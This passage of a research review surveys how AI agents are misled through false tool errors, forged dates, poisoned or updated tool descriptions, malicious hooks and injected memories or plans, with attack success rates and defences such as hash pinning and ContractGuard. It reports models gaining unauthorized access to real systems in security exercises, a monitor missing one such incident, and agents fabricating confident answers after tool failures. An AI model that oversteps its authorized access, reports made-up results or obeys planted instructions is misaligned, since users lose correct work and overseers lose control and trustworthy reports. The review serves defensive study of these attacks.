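Even if a runtime labelled every message correctly and the model followed every label, the agent could still act on something false. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example tries to enter Dana's meeting and the calendar tool returns an error. The error is correctly labelled as a tool result, which is where errors normally appear. The agent should probably try again if the error is genuine, but if it is false, trying again enters the meeting twice, and telling the user that the entry failed would also be wrong.

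### Why an agent accepts what its tools return

A person who doubts an error message from a calendar tool can open the calendar and look. An agent can call the calendar's search tool, but that tool usually runs on the same server as the one that reported the error. Other conditions are harder to check. An agent can learn whether a service requires a login only from that service's own description and replies. It has no clock, and it cannot leave the computer it is working on to find out whether that computer is part of a test.

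*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism. An operating system keeps a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set, and it reports failures as fixed codes. An agent receives the date as text, in the system prompt or a tool result, and failures as sentences. Fixed codes would leave an attacker less room to slip an instruction into a failure report, but the report could still be false, because whoever controls the tool also chooses the code.

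Tool reports can be wrong even without an attacker. Li and colleagues ran three coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in sealed containers and inspected the containers directly. In Claude Code, the command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. A tool's output also misled the researchers when it printed "deleted" for a command the coding tool had refused to run. They learned to judge each result by the state of the container. An agent in the same position could have checked by listing the files, but only if something had made it doubt the output.

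That doubt seems to depend heavily on whether the tool reports a problem. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and then returned unusable data. They counted replies that gave a value the tool had not supplied, repeated garbled data as the answer, or invented a policy as the reason for withholding the value. With a typical operator's prompt, none of the 172 cases in which the tool's status field read "error" produced such a reply. When the field read "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for data cut off before the value to 45.3% for a redacted value. The researchers also read the prompts that nine agent frameworks ship with and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

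Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found much the same with longer tasks. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail, for 2,100 runs in all. When the system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with an honest report of failure. When a tool returned a shortened result that looked complete, 38.3% ended with a confident wrong answer. One agent added up only the half of the rows it had received and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. DeepSeek-V4 did best overall, but still gave confident wrong answers in 27.2% of the runs with shortened results.

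In 91% of the runs where the data came back incomplete or malformed, the agent repeated the call no more than once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, so the agent needed another way to get the answer, which Kaynar and colleagues had built into every task.

An attacker who controls a tool can therefore benefit from hiding a failure as well as from inventing one. Some simple measures help with accidental failures. Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate of unsupported replies from 14.10% to 0.87% by requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model and a program that compared the final answer with the tool outputs, which lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. A competent forgery would probably pass both checks, because the data would look usable and the agent's answer would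 match it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) points out that benchmarks for tool use mostly assume reliable tools, so they rarely test how agents handle unreliable ones.

### False errors

Patel and Pai (2026) proposed in *VATS* that error messages carry "implicit authority". Developers want agents to recover from failures, so an error prompts the agent to take a corrective step, and an attacker who writes the error can choose that step.

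In their test the attacker controls one tool, which searches a codebase. The tool returns an error containing an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address. The agent has five tools and a short system prompt that leaves it to use its own judgement when a call fails. For comparison, the researchers also put instructions into search results that reported success. They scored each response on three measures:

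- action compliance rate, the share of responses in which the agent takes the attacker's action;
- detection evasion rate, the share in which it does not flag the instruction;
- benign task derailment rate, the share in which it abandons the user's task.

Average compliance was 16.7% for instructions in successful results and 50% for the unmodified error message. Patel and Pai conclude that delivering the attack through an error triples its success rate. The table shows how many messages each model obeyed. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than the two tested.

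| Model | Successful results | Unmodified error | All error messages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 9 of 39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 26 of 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 26 of 40 |

The two percentages are 2 of 12 and 2 of 4. If the four compliant responses had been distributed at random among these sixteen, the four responses to the error message would have included two or more of them about a quarter of the time. Results also varied by model. The error message did better on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, made no difference on GPT-5.5 and did worse on Qwen3-Coder.

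The comparison is also less controlled than Patel and Pai suggest. They describe the instructions in the two conditions as identical, but the successful result printed in their appendix asks for different material and gives a different reason. The error message makes the request a condition for trying again, so a model that complies may be responding to that reason rather than to the error itself. The comparison also uses only one tool and one attacker's goal.

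The paper's most striking figure, 100% compliance on every model, means that each model had obeyed at least one version of the error message after one round of an automated search. The search program altered the message in various respects, kept the three most effective versions and altered those again. The figure is therefore the best result of many attempts, and the instructions in successful tool results were not refined this way. Across all the error messages tried, compliance ranged from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for GLM-5.1. Selection raised even these rates somewhat, because the later messages were based on ones that had worked.

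The other two measures better reflect what a user would notice. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged an instruction that they obeyed, while GPT-5.5 flagged four of the nine it obeyed. Agents that complied dropped the user's search 80% of the time.

Patel and Pai ran one better-controlled comparison. They took five messages, presented each both as a structured error and as plain text, and read the reasoning that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before acting. GLM-5.1 reasoned that the instruction was a required step in 53% of the error runs and in none of the plain-text runs. But there were only 15 pairs per model, and all five messages had already succeeded against at least one model. They suggest that an error puts the model into a "corrective reasoning mode", though they call the existence of such a mode speculative. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but also with the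 model following any instruction that has a plausible link to its task.

Patel and Pai tried the same messages on two production coding tools, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and neither complied in any trial. Both tools flagged the instructions as attempts to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the instruction files in the repository and the rules that send risky commands to the user for approval. They also point out that both products have their own way of searching files. The forged failure did not block the task, because the agent could switch to a search that the attacker did not control. Production tools differ from bare models in so many ways that the test cannot show which differences mattered.

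*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is larger and gives a steadier estimate of how often false errors succeed, though on older models. It ran 2,000 attack cases of 12 types through real MCP tools. (This is not the Zhang of *AgentSentry*.) In the "false error" type, the tool replaces its normal response with an invented error and makes the result conditional on an unrelated harmful action. The attack succeeded in 39.21% of cases on average across ten models, ranging from 1.31% for GPT-5 to 85.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

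The same benchmark allows a rough check of whether errors have special authority. Tool responses presented as coming from the user succeeded more often on average than false errors, at 45.69%, although false errors did better on four of the ten models. Instructions in a document fetched by an uncompromised tool succeeded only 20% of the time on average. This lower rate gives Patel and Pai only limited support, because the attacker controlled the document rather than the tool, the wording differed, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 30% for the document and 1.31% for the false error.

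Both studies attach an instruction to every error, so neither measures what an agent does when a false error contains no instruction, as when the agent makes the calendar entry twice.

### False prerequisites and false status

Real services often require a preliminary step, such as logging in, fetching a token or reserving a slot. An agent learns of the requirement from the tool's description or from a reply that identifies what is missing. If the requirement is invented, an agent that adds the step is still following ordinary good practice.

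Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a test set called SIREN around such cases to evaluate a defence that checks planned tool calls against the user's request. They started from AgentDojo's simulated environments, expanded the toolset to 496 tools with overlapping functions and added random failures. An agent in SIREN cannot simply ignore all errors, because some are genuine. The attacker is a compromised tool provider, who can write both the descriptions that the agent reads while planning and the results it reads afterwards.

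The 959 cases fall into five types. The last two columns give the attack success rate without any defence.

| Case type | What is false | Cases | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit directive | A mandatory rule in a tool's description | 174 | 88.5% | 64.9% |
| Dependency trap | A claim that another tool must run before or after this one | 184 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Feature inducement | The promise of a more convenient tool | 179 | 65.4% | 54.2% |
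| Runtime hijacking | A reported state of the system, with a next step | 272 | 75.4% | 56.6% |
| Error hijacking | A reported error or restriction, with a way round it | 150 | 67.3% | 48.7% |

Across all cases, the attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Qwen3-max and 58.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Without an attack, Qwen3-max completed 79.6% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 65.3%. When attacked, Qwen3-max completed the user's task and avoided the attack in only 16.0% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12.9%.

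Of the attacks in SIREN, the dependency trap comes closest to a forged execution condition on its own. The agent only has to believe that its task requires one more tool call; it doesn't have to abandon the task or obey a stranger. In one case the extra tool also returns an apparent clearance, which seems to confirm the false requirement. A false report that the user has already approved an action exploits the same weakness, because the agent's evidence of approval is often just text in its context.

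On both models, false errors succeeded less often than false reports about the state of the system, which arrive through the same channel. This is not a controlled comparison, because the messages in the two groups differ in content, but it does not support the view that models give errors more authority than other tool results.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's ordinary injections, which sit in emails and other data. These succeeded 38.9% of the time against Qwen3-max and 16.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to models treating tool descriptions and feedback as binding constraints, and say that training a model to follow instructions closely makes this worse. That may be right, but a tool provider also has more control than the sender of an email, because the provider writes the whole description or result, while the sender controls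 only one passage of a result. Two models are also too few to show that closer instruction-following causes the weakness.

### The time

An agent may need today's date to decide whether a certificate has expired or whether a ban on new deployments is over. A false date can make an expired credential look valid or a forbidden change look permitted. Li and colleagues noticed that existing lists of attacks on agents had no category for time, and they tested this kind of attack in the eighth of their thirteen experiments.

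Li and colleagues first put a forged date in a note and gave the agents two tasks, one about renewing a certificate and one about respecting a freeze on changes. In 30 runs, no agent acted on the forged date. Each ran the computer's date command and used the result. The researchers had expected from the products' documentation that any text could set an agent's date, and they corrected their analysis.

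The result changed when a tool returned the false time. The agents accepted it in all 15 runs without checking a second source. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, so they were taking the time from the tool.

These findings are consistent because an agent that distrusts a note checks it by calling a tool, but has no comparable habit of distrusting the tool. The difference between the two conditions came from the model's behaviour, since the runtime did not enforce it. An agent without a command line could not have run the date command and might have done worse with the note.

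The experiment is small. Li and colleagues ran each condition five times on each of the three coding tools, all of which used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so the fifteen acceptances are evidence about one model in three settings. Five acceptances in five runs give a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 57%, so the researchers report only that they saw no exception.

False reports about the time are among the easier problems to fix. The timestamps in the session records followed the computer's clock in all 15 runs where they were checked, so the runtime had access to the right time. Li and colleagues recommend that the runtime give the model the time through a channel that tool output cannot override. Rules that depend on the date, such as a freeze on changes, should run as ordinary code outside the model.

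### Whether the setting is real

A model can also disbelieve a true date. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 saw the correct year, 2026, on machines it had reached and took it as proof that somebody had staged them. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the machines belonged to real outsiders.

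No attacker was involved in this case, and Anthropic believed what it wrote in the prompt. But the model was in the same position as if someone had forged the condition. The source it had most reason to trust had given it a false statement about its circumstances, and it could check only what arrived through its tools.

By September 2026 Anthropic had found four such incidents, in which a model gained unauthorized access to real systems during a security exercise. The four models were Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. They ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of that excuse in its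 September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after testing how the models had handled the evidence.

The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so in only three instances, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and passed over the question in the rest. The research model showed a milder form of the same bias during the stretch in which it was actively testing whether the internet was real. It read 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy read 66% of them that way. (Anthropic used language models to grade most of these answers, and advises more caution about the absolute rates than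 about the comparisons.)

Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to a harmful plan, it said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays whichever evidence it saw. When a line added to the tool output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

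So a model can keep acting on a false statement about its setting despite a good deal of contrary evidence, and it may voice doubt without acting on it. It is less certain how much of this the prompt caused, because the replays began partway through each run and cannot show what the models would have done if Anthropic had never told them that they were offline. Another cause was the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. When Anthropic added a reminder to stay within the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder.

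Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about what it had permission to do. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in 5.5% of cases. It never stopped when Anthropic changed the company's name to a fictitious one, and it stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a plain statement into its reasoning that the target was real. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding that its assigned target was gone.

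In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is better but still not good. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that was true, it is hard to tell how they would behave on real systems.

False beliefs about the setting can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one that checks a model's reasoning for reckless behaviour after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Relying on tool output to correct such beliefs is no safer. Mythos 5 abandoned its original approach because of text in a tool result, and an outsider who controls a tool could write the opposite there.

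## Altered tool descriptions and instruction files

Whoever supplies a tool can mislead an agent before the agent has called anything, because the tool's name, description and argument schema are already in the context. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a paper from the NDSS security conference of February 2026, write a tool as $t = (d, f, arg)$, where $d$ is the description, $f$ the code and $arg$ the arguments. At step $i$, with context $S_i$, the agent first selects tools and then runs them:

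$$T_i = \text{select}(S_i, D), \quad s_i = \text{exec}(T_i, S_i)$$

$D$ is the set of available tool descriptions, and $s_i$ is what the chosen tools return. The tools' code matters only in the second step. In the first, the model reads every description in $D$, including those of tools it will not choose.

Suppose the user of the mail and calendar assistant adds a currency converter written by a stranger. The converter's description is now in the context alongside the mail tool's description. If the converter's description includes a false rule about how this system sends email, the model may apply that rule to the next email, even if the converter is never used.

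### The disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning. The security company tested it on the coding agent Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read credential files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog left out most of what the agent was sending.

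In a second experiment, the company connected Cursor to a trusted mail server and a malicious server. A tool description from the malicious server misstated how the mail tool worked, and the agent sent the user's emails to the attacker even though the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. It also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it.

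These demonstrations on a single product established that the attacks were possible, but gave no success rates.

### Descriptions that are false from the start

The first large measurement came four months later. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each case they added one poisoned tool to the server's list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tool it tried to call. The attack counted as a success only if the agent chose one of the server's genuine tools to do the harm. In some cases the agent made the call the user wanted, but with one argument changed.

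Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Agents almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The rates count proposed calls, which the researchers did not check for actual harm, but they also leave out some agents that the description misled. If an agent called the poisoned tool itself, the researchers scored the attack as a failure, and this happened in 18.9% of the failed attacks they analyzed.

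They also took attack texts from InjecAgent, which were written for tool results, and placed them in tool descriptions. The attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.1% or less. A model's good score on a benchmark of poisoned tool results is therefore weak evidence that it resists poisoned tool descriptions.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3, which is fairly strong evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

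Newer results do not fit the conclusion well. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each through 11 agent frameworks and through OpenAI's plain interface. Most scenarios altered a description, and the others used routes such as argument schemas and tool results. The tools really ran, and a server the researchers controlled recorded whatever reached it. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 valid runs.

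| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safety training, a plausible explanation that they could not test. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

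The server received the planted secret in 255 runs (2.8% of valid runs). That figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called an attacker's tool, which in this experiment was a dummy that sent nothing.

The frameworks offered hardly any protection. Nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, and AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed outgoing calls. Neither inspected the tool descriptions. The researchers sent five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected all five.

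### Tools that change after approval

An update may change a tool after a user has carefully checked it. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, call this the tool update gap. They tested seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The user's task was to tidy a text file with a tool that was harmless at first. A later update was designed to make the agent leak a fake credential, place an unauthorised order or overwrite a research note.

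The researchers compared two kinds of tool update, with 2,100 planned tasks for each. The first changed the tool's description to request an additional call from the model, and it succeeded 20.2% of the time. For the research note, success required particular replacement text. Counting every unwanted change to the note would raise the overall rate to about 29.5%. The second changed the tool's code but left its name, description and schema alone. It succeeded in all but two tasks, and the user still received the correct text in 99.6% of them.

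The second kind makes the tool's description false, because the tool now does more than the description says. The model cannot detect this by reading more carefully. This is not context injection in the usual sense, since no false instruction is added to the context.

The timing of the change matters because checks usually happen only once. Kan and colleagues added a review by a language model before first use, which these products do not run by default. When the attack was present from the start, the review stopped it in all 105 test rounds if it was in the code and in 95 of 105 if it was in the description. When the same changes were delivered as updates, they got through because nothing triggered a second review.

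The agent program greatly affected how models responded to changed descriptions. With the same model, Claude Code made the additional call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none of 300. Shaikh and Montaruli found a narrow range across frameworks when they averaged over 18 models, but individual models' rates differed between frameworks by up to 36.5 points. A framework's surrounding prompts can evidently change how one model treats a description without making the framework safer in general.

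### One tool's influence on another

Li, Cui and colleagues studied a less conspicuous attack than the one in the shadowing experiment, where the malicious tool never had to run. In their attack, the tool runs, performs its described function and has an apparent reason to be there. It is described as preparing a popular tool's input or checking its output, so the agent calls it just before or after that tool. It can then harvest data by requesting it as an argument, or pollute data by altering what it passes on. In one example, a tool described as validating financial data raised a share price in that data by 10%.

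They built a program that generates such companions automatically and tested it on 66 real tools, 37 from the LangChain framework and 29 from LlamaIndex, with GPT-4o as the model. The program inserted a malicious tool into the work of 50 of them (75%), harvested data from 48 (72%) and polluted data from 45 (68%). A tool counted as vulnerable if one trial in five succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how often individual attempts succeeded.

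The rates per attempt, measured with the LangChain tools, depended on the model:

| Model | Malicious tool ran before the target | Malicious tool ran after the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Llama 4 Scout's rate was low partly because it used the tools poorly, often producing invalid calls or calling both at once. All three are older models.

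On a sample of ten target tools, four existing defences had little effect. Harvesting by a malicious tool placed before its target succeeded 49.4% of the time with no defence and between 50.0% and 59.0% with one. Two of the defences check tool output for foreign instructions or separate it from other text, but in this attack neither the request nor the result looks out of place. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest looking for leaked data and wrong behaviour instead of trying to recognise the malicious tool.

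### Instruction files, skills and hooks

Coding agents also load text that isn't presented as a tool, such as instruction files and skills. An instruction file, sometimes called a rules file, tells the agent how to work on a particular project. A skill contains instructions, often with examples and scripts. The agent treats both as guidance from someone entitled to give it, although any contributor to the project or publisher of the skill may have written them. Patel and Pai credited instruction files with helping two coding tools resist false errors, but those files can be tampered with in the same way.

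*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports from security companies: a March 2025 disclosure by Pillar Security about planted rules files in GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and a February 2026 study in which Snyk counted 1,467 malicious payloads in agent skills. Kan and colleagues mention research attacks that hide malicious logic in a skill's examples and templates.

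A hook is a configuration entry that makes the runtime run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. The model does not choose the command, which may never appear in its context. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied plugins that start out harmless and gain a malicious hook in a later update. In their example, Claude Code loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval.

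They ran 40 attack cases on each of 25 combinations of runtime and model, 1,000 runs in all, and confirmed the full effect in 77.0% of runs. The rate ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on Hermes. One of the ten attack aims was to alter tool output before the model reads it, so a hook can also produce a false tool result.

The researchers also tested how much the model itself resists these attacks. They delivered 50 malicious targets from *MCPTox* to Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in two ways. The attack succeeded in 28 cases when a hook only inserted the malicious text into the context, and in 46 when the hook carried out the action directly. The model's resistance explains only part of this gap, because the hook never fired in 12 of the text cases.

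### Pinning a description and asking again

Invariant Labs recommended that the client pin each tool description by its hash, a short value computed from the text that almost certainly changes if even one letter does. The client stores the hash when the user approves the tool and checks the description against it before later use. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls ten days after the disclosure. Yet none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli audited in 2026 compared a tool's successive descriptions.

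Pinning detects changes made to a tool description after the user approves it. It cannot detect that a description was already false at approval, because the stored hash matches the false text. It also misses the more successful attack in Kan and colleagues' study, because that attack did not change the description.

Hashing the code and its dependencies would catch that attack, at least for tools that run on the user's own machine, but it would also flag every harmless repair. Kan and colleagues tried allowing small changes and blocking large ones. The threshold that blocked all three of their malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

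A language model then reviewed each update. It rejected 98.3% of the malicious ones when the code was readable, but 85.0% of the attacks succeeded when the code was obfuscated. Running the updated tool in isolation and monitoring its actions worked better. This method detected all 30 malicious runs and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless ones. However, it missed an update that did nothing malicious during the test, and in a separate trial with long documents it took almost two minutes per check.

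When a pinned item changes, the client can ask the user to approve it again. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend approving each changed hook entry separately. When they modelled a system in which new hooks could not inherit the plugin's earlier approval, the attack success rate fell to zero. This result follows from the design, since the command never loads, but it does show that the missing check is a separate approval for new hooks.

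A second approval helps only if the user can see what the model will read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) finds that the approval view differs from the underlying metadata across three server implementations. But models do not necessarily follow invisible instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli's Unicode-encoding scenario failed in all 209 valid runs. A false description that the user can see may be the harder problem, because a user who approves tools every day has little reason to doubt that a converter needs to check a currency code.

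An automatic scan of the wording can do some of this work for the user. Shaikh and Montaruli's rule-based scanner rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. For hooks, three static scanners together missed 47.5% of the 40 malicious samples.

### Planning without the supplier's description

Another approach is to keep the supplier's text away from the planner. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a system called TRUSTDESC, which generates a tool's description from its code instead of using the supplier's. This should expose a description that does not match the code. It can help less when the important code runs on the supplier's server, because an attacker can hide the harmful part there, as Li, Cui and colleagues note.

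The system ACE first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, so a false tool description cannot add a step to the plan. But ACE then uses the descriptions to match each step to an available tool. When Li, Cui and colleagues tested ACE with GPT-4o on a request for the price of a ride, it always picked a malicious tool over the genuine one.

They also tested IsolateGPT, which runs tools in separate compartments and asks the user before one tool reads another's data. Its planner still reads the tool descriptions, and in all ten runs it scheduled a malicious tool right after the genuine one. Both tests were demonstrations on a single task, but the weakness is general. Some component has to choose a tool, and if it relies on the supplier's description, the supplier can influence the choice.

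### Checking declared preconditions and effects

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) replaces part of the free text with a contract that a program can check. A contract includes a tool's preconditions $R$, effects $E$, risk level and required authorisations $\alpha$. A tool can run when $R \subseteq s$, where $s$ is the set of facts that currently hold. A tool above the lowest risk level also needs $\alpha \subseteq s$. For a mail tool, $R$ might contain "a draft exists", $E$ "the email is sent" and $\alpha$ "the user has confirmed".

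Their earlier system uses these contracts to decide which tools the model may see. It searches for the lowest-weight sequence of tools that leads from $s$ to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, so injected text cannot make the model call a mail tool that is hidden from it.

This protection depends on the contracts being accurate. If a dangerous tool is falsely described as achieving the user's goal in one step, the program treats it as the shortest route and shows it to the model. Iyer and Babu found that the preconditions and effects need the most protection, because the program hides any tool that is not on the route, regardless of its risk label.

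Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

- It accepts a contract only from a trusted signer, which stops an outsider's forgery.
- It compares the contract with a signed reference record and restores any field that differs, which stops a trusted signer's tool from claiming an authorisation it has no right to grant.
- After the tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract did not declare, so a tool cannot quietly establish that the user has confirmed something.

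Iyer and Babu tested this on a simulated set of 100 tools, with an agent programmed to obey every injected instruction. For each of eight dangerous tools, they tried up to 256 combinations of false contract fields and false runtime effects. With only the first two checks, the attacker could still reach seven of the eight. The user's task could legitimately authorise the eighth. No combination succeeded when all three checks were used. Six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same result on a smaller set of attacks, and the checks blocked no honest tools.

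The result is exact for the simulation, but it depends on the reference record. If the record was false when someone signed it, ContractGuard will enforce the false version, a weakness it shares with a hash. Someone must also write down what each tool may do. The third check comes after the tool has run, so it can keep a false confirmation out of later decisions but cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. Kan and colleagues' malicious updates would probably pass this check if it examined only the tool's output, because they returned the right answer and did their damage elsewhere. Stopping them requires limits on the running code, such as which files it may open and which servers it may contact.

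## Tampered memory and session records

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the runtime has to store whatever the agent will need later and put it back into the context. It inserts summaries of conversations that have grown too long, and loads files of notes at the start of every session. To search larger stores, the runtime converts the user's request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and inserts the stored memories whose embeddings are closest. Some agents also write a plan and reread it after every step. Coding agents save a transcript of each session, which the runtime uses to rebuild the conversation when the user resumes it.

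A false tool result usually spoils one task, but if the mail and calendar assistant's note about the default meeting length is false, the assistant may keep scheduling meetings for the wrong length of time until somebody corrects it.

Patlan and colleagues distinguish two ways to plant a false memory. In direct memory injection, the attacker edits the stored record, which requires write access to the database or file. In indirect memory injection, the attacker has no such access and gets the agent to save the false memory itself, through a message or document that it reads in the course of its work. In their notation, the indirect version is

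$$c^* = (p_t, d_t, k, h_{t-1} \oplus c^*_{t-1})$$

The manipulated context from the previous step, $c^*_{t-1}$, is now part of the history, so an ordinary prompt injection can persist beyond the message that contained it.

### A shared memory in ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. When Patlan and colleagues studied it in March 2025, bots built with it managed more than $25 million. The framework stored the whole conversation history from every user and platform in one database and fed it back to the agent as context.

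The researchers sent an ElizaOS agent a message on Discord that combined an ordinary question with an invented record of earlier exchanges. The agent answered only the question, but the framework stored the entire message. When a user on X who had never dealt with the attacker later asked the same agent to transfer cryptocurrency, the false record was in its context, and the agent sent the money to the attacker's wallet. The researchers also tampered with memory directly by inserting an entry into the database of an agent for the Cosmos network. That agent then paid the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named. Both demonstrations ran on test networks.

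The CrAIBench benchmark compares the effects of prompt injection and memory injection by adding a simulated memory to AgentDojo. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading and voting, and 564 attacks. The core of the false text was the same for both types of injection, but prompt injection placed it in tool results inside a persuasive message, while memory injection placed it among the agent's memories with a neutral introduction.

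Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models tested: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four. Prompt injection hardly ever worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but memory injection still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model tested. Telling the agent to distrust retrieved content, or to ask the user before any transaction, made prompt injection much less successful but had much less effect on memory injection.

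The comparison starts with the false memory already in place, so it measures how readily a model acts on a false memory, not how easily an attacker can plant one. The benchmark also supplied memories alongside the user's request, while the injected text arrived in tool results, so part of the gap may come from models giving user messages more authority than tool results. Real memory systems often add memories to the user's request too, so the danger is real even if models place no special trust in memory.

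Fine-tuning worked much better than warnings. On 121 memory injections, it cut the attack success rate of Qwen-2.5-14B from 85.1% to 1.7% and raised the share of cases in which the model did the user's task correctly from 44.6% to 85.1%. But each test task took a single step, and the training data contained memory injections in similar blockchain tasks, so it is unclear how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of false memory.

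### Injected plans

A follow-up from June 2025, *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), tested two agents that browse the web. One of them, Agent-E, keeps no memory between sessions, but an attacker can still tamper with its stored plan. Its planner writes a list of steps, a second component carries them out in the browser, and the planner consults the list again after each step. In a plan injection, the attacker adds steps to this list, and the agent treats them as its own earlier decisions.

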